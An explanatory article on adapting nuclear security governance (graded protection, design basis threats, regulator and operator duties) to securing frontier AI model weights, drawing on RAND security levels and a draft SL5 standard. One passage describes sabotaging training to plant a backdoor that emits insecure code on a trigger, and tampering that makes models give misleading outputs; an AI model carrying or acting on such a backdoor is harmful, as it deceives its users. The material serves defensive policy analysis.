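# Applying nuclear security governance to frontier AI: graded protection, regulators and operators

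## What is nuclear security governance, and why apply it to frontier AI?

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other deliberate attacks involving nuclear or other radioactive material. Its governance consists of the laws, official guidance and division of duties that set out who decides how strong the protection must be, who provides it and who checks it. States developed these arrangements for plutonium stores, fuel factories and power reactors. Policy researchers now ask whether similar arrangements could protect frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the companies that build them.

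Nuclear security and frontier AI security share a problem. An organisation, often a private company, holds something that could do great harm in the wrong hands. The people who want it may include foreign intelligence services with far more money and patience than the organisation's own security staff. Nuclear law sets out who must do what in that situation, and states have worked with those rules for decades.

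### Security, safety and safeguards

Nuclear security has two neighbours, and writers on AI often run all three together.

Nuclear safety deals with accidents, such as the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. Nuclear security deals with adversaries, such as a burglar who steals plutonium from a storage building or an employee who deliberately disables a reactor's cooling pumps. Safeguards deal with the conduct of governments. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, check that a state has declared its nuclear material and is not moving any of it into a weapons programme.

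The state is therefore the protector in nuclear security but the party under inspection in safeguards. In *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*, Nilsson (2025) calls nuclear security a solely national responsibility and warns that its objectives differ from those of non-proliferation, although people often speak of their common goals.

The line between safety and security is less clear. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA acknowledges that no exact distinction exists. Security concerns intentional acts, while safety concerns harm from radiation whatever the cause. Both depend on plant design, access control and emergency plans, and measures for one can interfere with the other. For example, a door that keeps intruders out may trap workers inside during a fire. The IAEA's *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime*, its top-level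 security guidance from 2013, therefore asks states to design the two sets of measures together so that neither compromises the other.

AI terminology is looser. "AI safety" can mean preventing a model's own errors, its misuse by customers or its theft. In nuclear usage, theft is a security matter, and a model that gives bad medical advice without anyone intending it is a safety matter. An international inspection to find out whether a government is secretly training a prohibited model would be a form of safeguards. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" to inspect foreign data centres therefore draw on safeguards. Nuclear security law offers them little help, because it gives no state a right to inspect another's facilities. "Safeguards" also has another meaning in AI, where developers use it for the filters and refusals that stop a model from helping criminals. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear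 Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) uses "AI safeguards" in that sense.

### The state, the regulator and the operator

Nuclear security divides the work among the state, the regulator and the operator. The state has overall responsibility. It passes the laws, assesses the threat and creates the public bodies. The regulator turns the law into requirements, grants licences, inspects facilities and punishes violations. Nuclear texts call it the competent authority, though that term also covers police, customs and intelligence agencies with nuclear security duties. The operator holds the licence to run a facility and is the one that protects it. In the United States, for example, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power plants under it, and the companies that run the plants must meet the commission's security requirements.

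Under the IAEA's 2013 guidance, the regulator should be functionally and financially independent of the companies it regulates and of any body that promotes nuclear energy. A ministry whose job is to make the industry grow should not also decide how many guards the industry needs. The operator has the prime responsibility for security, but the IAEA also wants a procedure for the state to take over if there is no licensed operator, so that someone is always responsible for the material. The IAEA (2024) has since proposed a revision of this guidance.

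The guidance is advisory, and the binding text is the 2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The original 1979 convention dealt mainly with material in international transport. The Amendment extended the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage. States adopted it on 8 July 2005, but it entered into force only on 8 May 2016. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's undated web page *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* gives the number of parties as 138.

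Twelve Fundamental Principles, lettered A to L, form its core. The table summarizes them from the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy of the treaty, *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005). An asterisk marks the eight that matter most for AI.

| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| A. Responsibility of the state* | The state alone answers for establishing and maintaining protection within its territory |
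| B. International transport | A state's responsibility follows the material abroad until another state properly takes it over |
| C. Legislative and regulatory framework | National law sets requirements and provides for licensing, inspection and sanctions |
| D. Competent authority* | The regulator has adequate powers, competence, money and staff, and is independent of bodies that promote or use nuclear energy |
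| E. Licence holders* | Operators have the prime responsibility for carrying out protection |
| F. Security culture* | Every organisation involved gives due priority to security habits and attitudes throughout its staff |
| G. Threat* | Protection follows the state's current evaluation of the threat |
| H. Graded approach* | Requirements take account of the threat, the nature and attractiveness of the material, and the consequences of theft or sabotage |
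| I. Defence in depth* | An attacker has to overcome several layers of technical, personnel and organisational protection |
| J. Quality assurance | Programmes give confidence that security activities meet their requirements |
| K. Contingency plans | Operators and authorities prepare and exercise plans for theft and sabotage |
| L. Confidentiality* | The state sets rules to protect information whose disclosure would weaken security |

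The principles work as a sequence. The state evaluates the threat (G), and the regulator uses that evaluation to set stronger or weaker requirements for different targets (H). The operator meets those requirements with several layers of protection (E and I), and the regulator checks the result (D). Two instruments put this sequence into practice. One is a table that sorts nuclear material into three categories. The other is the design basis threat, the state's description of the attackers an operator must be able to withstand.

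None of the eight marked principles depends on the physics of radiation. Each would still make sense as an instruction if "nuclear material" were replaced with "AI models", however hard it might be to carry out. The other four are less useful as lessons for AI, because Principle B concerns the shipment of physical goods, and C, J and K would fit almost any industrial regulation.

The treaty is also less demanding than the list suggests. States must apply the principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and the treaty does not cover military material. A state may also exempt material if it reasonably judges, given the material's quantity, attractiveness and potential for harm, that no such regime is needed. For that material, the treaty calls only for "prudent management practice". An AI regime modelled on the treaty would also leave a good deal to each state's discretion.

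### What an AI company has to protect

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program that turns text or images into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and converts the result into an answer. The model weights are the numbers that the program learns and multiplies its inputs by. They start as random values. During training, the developer's computers run huge amounts of data through the network, measure how far each output is from the desired one and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips.

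A finished model is a file. One with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Anyone who copies a model's weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without paying for the training. A company that sells access over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but it can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's machines. A thief can also retrain the copy until it stops refusing. Case Lackner and Kara note that malicious users can easily disable the protections in open-weight models too, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

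The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Case Lackner and Kara quote, defines frontier models as the current state of the art, "a collection which will shift over time as the field progresses". *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, applies a similar test to developers. It counts those whose systems match or exceed the most capable models available and pose elevated risks if misused, stolen or compromised. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because its rivals have improved.

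An attacker's most obvious goal would be to steal the weights. Stealing them would save a government with a lagging AI industry the cost of training, and would give a criminal group a model that nobody supervises.

An attacker may instead aim to sabotage training. Corrupting the training data or the software on the chips can waste months of expensive computing, or leave a hidden flaw in a model that otherwise seems to work. A model with a backdoor, for example, behaves normally until it meets a trigger that the attacker chose, and then produces, for instance, code with a security hole.

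An attacker can also tamper with a finished model by altering its weights or the software and instructions around it. Mitch and colleagues point out that security lapses during development could cause models used by governments to produce false or misleading outputs. This could be serious if the armed forces use such a model to plan operations or analysts use it on secret intelligence.

The nuclear definition of sabotage fits these last two cases only loosely. The treaty defines sabotage by its possible result, which is harm to people or the environment from radiation. The company that built a sabotaged model may see no sign of damage, and the harm may appear much later, among customers who had no part in the model's security.

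### Two questions with one vocabulary

"AI and nuclear security" can also refer to protecting nuclear facilities against attackers who use AI. Nilsson considers, for example, how AI could help a thief estimate response times at a nuclear site, and how better image recognition could help the site's guards control access. Case Lackner and Kara ask how far frontier models could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant.

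The main question here is the reverse, with the AI model as the target and nuclear security as a pattern for protecting it. The two questions overlap when a thief steals a model from an AI company and uses it, free of the developer's restrictions, to plan an attack on a nuclear plant. They still call for different measures by different people, because better security at an AI company does nothing about models that anyone can download, and better security at a reactor does not keep spies out of a data centre.

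### Why a company may protect too little

The main argument for outside rules is economic. A company deciding how much to spend on security weighs the cost against its own expected loss. If most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, the company leaves that harm, which economists call an externality, out of its calculation.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company faces a 10 per cent chance each year that someone steals its best model, and a security measure costing $50 million a year would cut the chance to 2 per cent. A theft would cost the company $500 million in lost business and the rest of the world $10 billion. For the company, the measure prevents an expected loss of 8 per cent of $500 million, or $40 million a year, which is less than the measure costs. For society as a whole, it prevents 8 per cent of $10.5 billion, or $840 million a year. The company therefore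 declines the measure, even though it is worth almost seventeen times its cost to society. Liability law could in principle make the company pay for the harm to others, but a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

Mitch and colleagues compared security rules in several American industries and concluded that the chemical and nuclear regimes exist to prevent catastrophes whose victims are mostly outsiders. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and a site's owner has too little commercial reason to spend on security in proportion to the danger to these people. The RAND study applies the same argument to AI. If someone stole or misused an advanced model, most of the harm would fall on the public, so market incentives alone will not produce enough protection.

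Even an AI company with no rivals would ignore losses that fall on strangers. Competition gives companies a further reason to skimp on security, since a less careful rival can put the time and money it saves into its next model. Companies that fear losing ground to careless rivals can agree on a common standard and enforce it among themselves, as the payment card industry did after widespread fraud. They have much less reason to spend money protecting strangers, so the externality is an argument for state intervention.

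An AI company has strong reason to guard its weights, which are among its most valuable possessions. Several developers have voluntarily published security policies, and many have the money and skill to carry them out. In the example above, a company that stood to lose $5 billion from a theft would buy the measure without any prompting. The shortfall is therefore mainly in the most expensive measures, those against a foreign intelligence service, where Mitch and colleagues most doubt that the market will provide enough protection. They also cite former employees of leading AI companies who described a lax approach to safety and security.

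The size of the harm to outsiders is much harder to establish. Mitch and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that AI, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, offered little precedent for a private company's security lapse seriously harming society. In their view, the choice of regime depends on how policymakers judge the risk. Those who expect catastrophe have grounds for strict, compulsory standards, while those who expect less harm may prefer industry certification or voluntary cooperation. But strict rules favour large companies over small ones, and they may slow American developers while competitors in China operate without such rules.

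A good rationale does not guarantee that a security regime will last or work. The legal authority for the American chemical security rules expired in 2023, and the responsible agency can no longer enforce them, even though people still live near the plants. Companies publish so little about their security performance that Mitch and colleagues could draw no firm conclusion about which regimes protect best. The nuclear regime is appealing as a model for AI governance because it divides duties logically and has been used for a long time, but there is also little public measurement of how well it stops attackers.

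## How does nuclear security match protection to risk?

Under the graded approach, the state sets the strength of protection according to the harm an attack could do. A university reactor with a little low-enriched fuel therefore needs less protection than a factory that handles plutonium. The state also describes the attackers that the protection must stop. It grades theft and sabotage separately, because the material most useful for making a bomb may not be the material that would do the most damage if someone blew it up on site.

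The rules for grading come mainly from two texts. Annex II of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material has a table dividing material into three categories. The IAEA's advisory *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011) has the same kind of table and adds what a state should require for each category. Specialists call it by its IAEA information circular number, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5.

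In the Centre for International Law's text of the treaty, Annex I attaches levels of protection to the categories only for international transport. For a factory or a storage building, Principle H obliges the state to grade its requirements but does not specify details such as quantities in kilograms or fence heights. Revision 5 supplies much of that detail.

### Grading material by its use to a thief

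A nuclear explosive needs uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235, or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of that isotope. Enrichment raises the share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and around 90 per cent for weapons. A thief who stole low-enriched uranium would still need an enrichment plant to make a weapon, and a plant is far harder to hide than the stolen material.

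The category therefore depends on the type of material, its enrichment and its quantity. The limits below follow the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Appendix M to Part 110*, which reproduces the table from Revision 5. For uranium, the weights include only the uranium-235 in the material.

| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
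| Uranium enriched to at least 20% | At least 5 kg | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to at least 10%, under 20% | None | At least 10 kg | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched above the natural level, under 10% | None | None | At least 10 kg |

Uranium-233, an isotope that reactors can make from thorium, has the same limits as plutonium. The plutonium limits have not changed since the original Convention opened for signature in 1980 (text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists).

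Enrichment can matter more than weight in determining uranium's security category. Forty kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent contain 7.9 kg of uranium-235, which puts them in Category III. The same weight enriched to 20 per cent contains 8 kg, only 100 grams more, but belongs two categories higher, in Category I.

Nuclear material can be placed in a lower category if its radiation makes it hard to steal. Fuel that has spent time in a reactor may be so radioactive that anyone handling it without heavy shielding would soon fall ill. Revision 5 allows a state to lower the category of some irradiated fuel by one level while the dose rate one metre from the unshielded fuel exceeds one gray per hour, enough to cause radiation sickness in about an hour. The reduction ends when radioactive decay brings the dose rate below that threshold.

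### What each category requires

The material's category determines where an operator may use and store it. Revision 5 describes three kinds of nested area, so that a thief who wants the most dangerous material must get through all three.

| Category | Where the material must be | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| III | At least a limited access area | Controlled entry, means of detecting intruders, and guards or police able to respond |
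| II | A protected area inside a limited access area | A physical barrier with sensors, few entrances, searches, background checks for people who enter without an escort, and a permanently staffed alarm station |
| I | An inner area inside a protected area | A further layer of detection, access control and delay, a hardened room for storage, and constant surveillance of people at work, for example by a second worker |

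A laboratory with 1.9 kg of unirradiated plutonium holds Category II material, so it needs a protected area with a barrier, sensors and a staffed alarm station. If a delivery brings the stock to 2.1 kg, the material enters Category I. The laboratory must then build an inner area within the protected area, store the plutonium in a hardened room and make sure nobody works with it unobserved.

A thief would find 1.9 kg of plutonium almost as useful as 2.1 kg, and both amounts fall well short of the roughly 6 kg in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The limit between them is administrative, but it lets an operator and an inspector weigh the same plutonium and reach the same answer without arguing about how a terrorist might use it.

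A fixed line also gives operators a reason to stay below it. To avoid the cost of an inner area, the laboratory might refuse the delivery or return plutonium it no longer needs. Either step would also reduce the danger. In *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, its 2018 guide to applying Revision 5, the IAEA mentions a similar step, in which an operator replaces material with something less attractive to thieves. The laboratory might instead try to evade the line by splitting the 2.1 kg between two cupboards in the same room, but the guide includes a method for counting separate items together when a state assigns a category.

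### Grading sabotage by its consequences

The category table works poorly for sabotage. A power reactor's fresh fuel, enriched to perhaps 4 per cent, belongs in Category III however many tonnes the plant holds. But an attacker who destroyed the plant's cooling systems could melt the core and spread radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. States therefore need a separate scale for sabotage, based on the harm from radiation.

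The state first defines unacceptable radiological consequences, the level of harm from a release of radiation that it will not tolerate. Revision 5 lets each state express that level as a radiation dose to people near the site, an amount of radioactive material that escapes, or an event inside the plant, such as damage to the reactor core.

Analysts then work out what a saboteur could do at each facility. They assume that the sabotage succeeds, and they ignore the guards, the fences and any measures to limit the damage afterwards. Counting these protections would make the assessment circular, because a heavily guarded reactor would appear to pose little risk, and its operator could use that result to argue for fewer guards.

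If the possible harm stays below the state's threshold, the operator still has to control access to safety equipment. Above the threshold, requirements increase with the possible harm. Sabotage at some facilities, including nuclear power plants, could cause what Revision 5 calls high radiological consequences. Operators of these facilities must identify vital areas, which contain the equipment or material that a saboteur would need to reach, such as cooling pumps, control systems and emergency power supplies. Each vital area lies inside a protected area and has its own access controls and alarms.

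The operator has to satisfy both scales. A store of fresh plutonium may need Category I protection mainly to prevent theft, while a power plant may need almost as much protection to prevent sabotage. The IAEA gives the example of a state whose only nuclear facility is a research reactor with Category III material. If that state decides to build a power plant, it has to review its whole system of protection, even though the plant's fresh fuel may be no more useful to a thief than the research reactor's material.

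The category limits are mostly the same in all states, but each state sets its own sabotage threshold. The IAEA's guidance gives states a common method but does not specify how much harm is unacceptable, so two governments could require different protection for identical reactors because one tolerates less harm than the other.

### Choosing the attackers

A fence that keeps out a burglar may delay a trained armed group by only a few seconds. The state therefore has to decide which attackers an operator must withstand, and it does so in the design basis threat (DBT). Similarly, an engineer designing a sea wall has to choose a wave height for it to withstand, even though higher waves are possible.

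A DBT starts from a broader document, the national threat assessment. The IAEA's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, describes the process. Government agencies gather information about everyone who might credibly attack nuclear material or facilities. Intelligence services, police, the armed forces, customs officers and computer security centres contribute. The agencies also draw on foreign governments, Interpol, published sources and operators' incident reports. They judge how far they trust each piece of information and discard what they do not find credible.

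The assessment covers each possible attacker's motives, intentions and capabilities. The IAEA list includes the size of the group, its weapons, explosives, tools and vehicles, its computer skills, its money, its knowledge of the site and its members' willingness to die. It also includes help from insiders, whether willing, coerced or deceived. Attackers may combine methods, for example by forging electronic passes before an armed raid or tampering with equipment before the supplier delivers it.

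The threat assessment covers the attackers thought to exist, including any that no private company could stop. The design basis threat (DBT) specifies what an operator must be able to stop. A designated authority, often the nuclear regulator, writes it in consultation with other agencies. The IAEA divides the drafting into five tasks, which a made-up example can illustrate.

Suppose a small coastal state's threat assessment describes metal thieves, a terrorist group that can send six people with rifles and explosives, a criminal gang with skilled hackers, and a hostile foreign army.

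1. The drafters screen the assessment for attackers who are relevant to the targets. They drop the metal thieves, who have neither the interest nor the skill to reach the plutonium.
2. They collate the characteristics of the others, including the terrorists' weapons and the gang's computer skills.
3. They adjust the result for policy. The government raises the group from six attackers to eight because it wants a margin for error, and it leaves the foreign army to its own armed forces.
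4. They tailor the description to the site. A plant on the coast may have to consider boats, which would make no sense for a laboratory inland.
5. They settle the final text and establish it as the DBT.

The DBT departs most clearly from intelligence work in the policy adjustment. According to the IAEA, governments may consider cost, public confidence and what the state and the operator can realistically do. Operators can also comment on the financial and operational effects of a proposed DBT. Consulting them is sensible because they know their sites, but they also have an interest in a DBT that assumes weaker attackers. A regulator that accepts every complaint about cost could end up with a DBT that covers only the attackers its industry can afford to stop.

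The state remains responsible for defending the operator against attackers beyond the DBT. The operator's defences may slow these attackers down, and its staff may have to help, but the state must plan the response. In the example, the company must withstand eight armed attackers, while the armed forces must deal with an invasion.

### Keeping the threat secret and current

A state protects the details of its design basis threat (DBT) as sensitive information. A group that knew a plant had prepared for eight attackers could bring twelve, and one that knew which explosives the plant had considered could look for others. The supporting documents may also reveal the sources of the intelligence behind the DBT. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a general description of the attackers in its regulations but withholds details such as their number.

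Secrecy limits public oversight. People who live near a plant cannot judge whether the DBT is strong enough, and outside experts can examine only the published part. Both groups must rely on the regulator, on other agencies with access to the secret documents and on whatever checks the legislature can carry out.

The authorities review the threat assessment and the DBT on a set cycle, and may also review them after an attack or when the threat changes. If a danger is too urgent to wait for a revision, the IAEA recommends that authorities and operators deal with it at once and update the DBT afterwards. For instance, a new type of drone might call for temporary measures long before several ministries could agree on changes to the DBT.

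Even a current design basis threat (DBT) may not cover future attackers. The IAEA warns that defences designed only against known threats might fail against new ones, and it recommends considering credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. For a new facility, a state may plan for a stronger adversary than current intelligence suggests, because thicker walls cost less during construction than after the plant opens.

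### Testing whether the guards arrive in time

Designers can test a protection plan against the attackers described in the design basis threat (DBT). Physical protection depends on detection, delay and response. Sensors or staff must notice the attackers, barriers must slow them, and an armed force must reach them before they finish. Detection includes the time a guard needs to check a camera and decide whether the alarm is real.

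The basic requirement is that, once intruders are detected, the remaining barriers delay them for longer than the guards take to respond. Delay before detection does not help, because the guards have not yet started responding. For example, a vault door that takes an hour to cut through is useless if the first alarm sounds when the thieves are already driving away.

The point by which guards must stop attackers depends on what the attackers want. The IAEA distinguishes between denying attackers access to the target, stopping them before they complete their task, and containing them so that they cannot take material past a certain boundary. Containment may be enough against thieves, because guards can still catch them on the way out, but it does not protect against saboteurs, who succeed once they cause the damage, whether or not they escape.

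The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a building contains 2.1 kg of plutonium in a hardened storeroom. Each alarm, if it works, sounds when attackers begin to break through the barrier. The response force then needs 12 minutes to get into position.

| Attackers' step | Time needed | Chance of detection | Time left for thieves | Time left for saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through the fence | 1 minute | 50% | 20 minutes | 16 minutes |
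| Cross the yard | 1 minute | None | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Break open the building | 4 minutes | 60% | 18 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Break into the storeroom | 8 minutes | 70% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Pack the plutonium or set off explosives | 2 minutes | None | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Carry the plutonium past the fence | 4 minutes | None | 4 minutes | Not needed |

All three alarms come early enough for the response force to interrupt thieves, meaning to get into position in time. The thieves escape interruption only if every alarm misses them. If the alarms work independently, the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the probability of interruption is 0.94.

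Getting there in time is not enough, because the force still has to win. The probability of neutralisation is the chance that it stops the attackers once it has interrupted them. Analysts multiply the two:

**effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation**

If the force would win 85 per cent of the time, effectiveness against theft is 0.94 × 0.85, or about 0.80, which means the thieves would fail in about four out of five attempts.

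The same building is less well protected against sabotage. The storeroom alarm leaves only 10 minutes, which is too little for a response force that needs 12. Only the alarms at the fence and the building door come early enough, and the chance that both miss the attackers is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. The probability of interruption therefore falls to 0.80, and effectiveness to 0.80 × 0.85, or 0.68.

The calculation also helps the operator decide what to buy. If the response force could arrive in 9 minutes, the storeroom alarm would become useful against saboteurs, and effectiveness would rise to about 0.80. A storeroom door that took three minutes longer to break would have the same effect. Training that raised the force's chance of winning from 85 to 95 per cent would bring effectiveness only to 0.76. A fence that took ten minutes longer to cut would add nothing in this example, because the fence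 alarm already gives enough warning and the later alarms would still leave the force the same amount of time.

### What the calculation can miss

The result depends heavily on its inputs. An operator can measure how long a barrier withstands a particular tool, and the IAEA suggests that a regulator could have an independent third party test samples using the capabilities in the DBT. The chance of winning a gunfight is much harder to measure. Analysts estimate it from computer combat simulations, discussions around a map and live exercises, including mock attacks ("force-on-force" exercises). A figure of 0.85 may therefore look as precise as a measurement but depend on a good deal of judgement.

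The 6 per cent figure also assumes that the three alarms fail independently. An insider in the alarm station could switch them all off, and a hacker might do the same from outside, so the chance that all three fail could be far higher than 6 per cent. Attackers will also look for an easier route, so analysts have to test several paths and pay most attention to the one where protection is least effective.

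An effectiveness of 0.80 applies only if an attack takes place and only against the attackers described in the DBT. It does not mean that the site has a 20 per cent chance of losing its plutonium each year, or that the site could stop a group three times as large.

A technician who stole 20 grams of plutonium a week would have more than a kilogram after a year, and might never have to cut a fence or outrun guards. Revision 5 therefore recommends that operators combine physical protection with nuclear material accounting, which means recording how much material they have, where it is and whether any is missing. Accounting can reveal a slow theft that perimeter sensors miss, and can deter one if employees know that someone will weigh the material again.

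### Prescriptive and performance-based rules

A regulator can write two kinds of rule based on the design basis threat (DBT). A prescriptive rule specifies the measures an operator must take, such as a fence of a certain height, a particular lock or a minimum number of guards. A performance-based rule specifies the result, such as stopping the attackers described in the DBT with a certain level of effectiveness, and lets the operator choose how to achieve it.

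Under a performance-based rule, the storeroom's operator could meet the target with a stronger door or a faster response force. The IAEA gives a similar example of a system that delays attackers only briefly but compensates with a rapid and effective response. Under a prescriptive rule that called for a thicker fence, the operator would have to buy the fence even though it would not improve the result.

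Performance-based rules suit valuable targets and unusual sites, but they demand more of the operator, the regulator and the state. The operator needs staff who can design a system and test it against attack scenarios. The regulator needs experts who can tell when an analysis overstates how well the system protects the site. The state has to share parts of the DBT or the threat assessment with the operator, who must keep them secret. The IAEA acknowledges that a shortage of money or expertise may influence a state's decision to use a DBT, but recommends that the state find the resources if it needs that level of assurance.

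Prescriptive rules are easier to follow and inspect. An inspector can measure a fence in a few minutes, and the operator does not need to see secret intelligence. For low-risk material, the state may base a list of standard measures on a representative threat statement, which is a more general description of likely attackers for a whole class of material or facilities. The IAEA considers prescription particularly suitable where both the threat and the possible consequences are low, for example for Category III material in a fairly peaceful place.

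The choice between prescriptive and performance-based rules also affects who is to blame when protection fails. If the state prescribes every measure and the operator installs and maintains them, a successful attack suggests that the state prescribed the wrong measures. The IAEA notes that the operator is then responsible only for making each measure work, while the state has the prime responsibility for whether the measures are sufficient. This fits poorly with Principle E, which gives operators the prime responsibility for carrying out protection. A performance-based rule leaves more of the responsibility with the operator, who chose the design and has to demonstrate that it works.

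States can combine performance-based and prescriptive approaches. They can set performance targets for the most dangerous material and prescribe standard measures for the rest. Or they can prescribe some measures everywhere, such as background checks and the protection of sensitive information, and let operators design the remaining measures around the DBT. The IAEA advises even states that prefer prescription to base their requirements on a DBT where an operator holds Category I material or sabotage could have high radiological consequences.

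## Which attackers should an AI company have to withstand?

The state tells a nuclear operator which attackers it must withstand, whereas an AI company usually draws up its own list, based on its security team's view of who might want its models and how hard they would try. If the team underestimates the attackers, people outside the company may be harmed.

A design basis threat (DBT) for AI would cover many of the same topics as a nuclear one. Rifles and explosives would matter less, though attackers could still storm a data centre. The drafters would need far more detail on computer attacks, such as whether the attackers hold a stock of software flaws unknown to the manufacturers. They would also have to specify what the attackers want, because copying the weights, corrupting a training run and stealing research ideas require different defences.

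The government is the natural choice to write the description of these attackers. Its intelligence services may know which foreign agencies are interested in which companies, while a company can only guess. The companies would comment on drafts, as nuclear operators do. So far, the usual terms for describing attackers on AI companies come from a research organisation.

### Five classes of attacker

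*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines what it would take to stop someone from stealing a frontier model's weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. These range from cracking passwords and bribing employees to picking up the signals that computers give off and taking over the site by military force. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere.

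The study sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC). The table condenses the definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill, working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
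| OC2 | One capable professional, working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, working for several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and state resources, working for a year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
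| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states most want to succeed |

The budget grows only tenfold between OC3 and OC4. More importantly, the attackers gain the powers of a state, such as legal cover and access to communications networks. A state can order a telephone company to hand over its traffic, which a criminal gang cannot do however many hackers it hires.

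The classes describe operations, and one country can mount operations of several classes. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A company that fears such a state therefore has to know how high its model ranks among that state's priorities, which is a strong reason for the company's own government to write the threat statement.

The number of attempts matters too. RAND's experts scored how likely a single operation was to succeed with each method, and the study warns that repeated attempts raise the overall chance. If 20 independent operations each have a 5 per cent chance of stealing a model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A DBT for AI might therefore need to specify how often to expect attacks as well as how strong the attackers are.

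### From attackers to security levels

RAND matched each class of attacker with a security level. SL1 should stop OC1 operations, SL2 should stop most OC2 operations, and so on up to SL5. The researchers assigned each security measure to the level for the weakest class that could plausibly carry out the attack it was meant to prevent. Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

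Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 consists of ordinary good practice, such as asking for a second proof of identity at login. SL2 applies industry best practice throughout the company but does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds protection against insiders, mainly by reducing the number of people who can access the weights and making it hard for those people to copy them. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, while SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight.

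RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart the relevant attackers, but SL5 only as a system for which someone could "plausibly" make that claim. In mid-2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. A government writing a DBT for the upper levels would have to choose between these views with little public evidence to guide it.

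RAND's levels are also narrower than a design basis threat, because they cover theft of the weights but not sabotage. They are not binding, and RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. But the levels do give companies and governments a common way to specify which attackers they have in mind.

### A draft standard for the highest level

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn the highest level into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for a non-profit task force that wants frontier developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first version is a preliminary draft that concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips with better security features.

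The draft adopts RAND's OC5 as its main adversary and adds a motive for the attack. Its primary case is a company close to automating its own AI research. A model that can do that research could be worth more inside the company than as a product, and a rival government would have strong reasons to steal or disrupt it. The draft therefore calls for protecting research, software, training data and model outputs as well as weights, against both theft and sabotage.

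The requirements are an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds instructions for a particular use. For example, one NIST control requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation decide which ones. The SL5 draft tells companies to concentrate on operations involving their most sensitive models and the keys that encrypt them. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must hold the highest staff clearance. A company that already follows the NIST catalogue can easily see what it would have to change.

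Under the draft, the company does its sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the models run in smaller "weight enclaves", and hardware limits how fast data can leave each one. If, for illustration, a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is one megabit per second, copying the whole model out would take about 185 days. Like a strong storeroom door at a nuclear site, the limit delays the thief, and it works best if someone notices the theft early.

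Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough against a foreign intelligence service, or whether software can reliably detect malicious training data. They also doubt that encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state. If the links cannot, companies would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* covers the narrower problem of designing SL5 buildings that only run finished models. Even in these buildings, the operator has to accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

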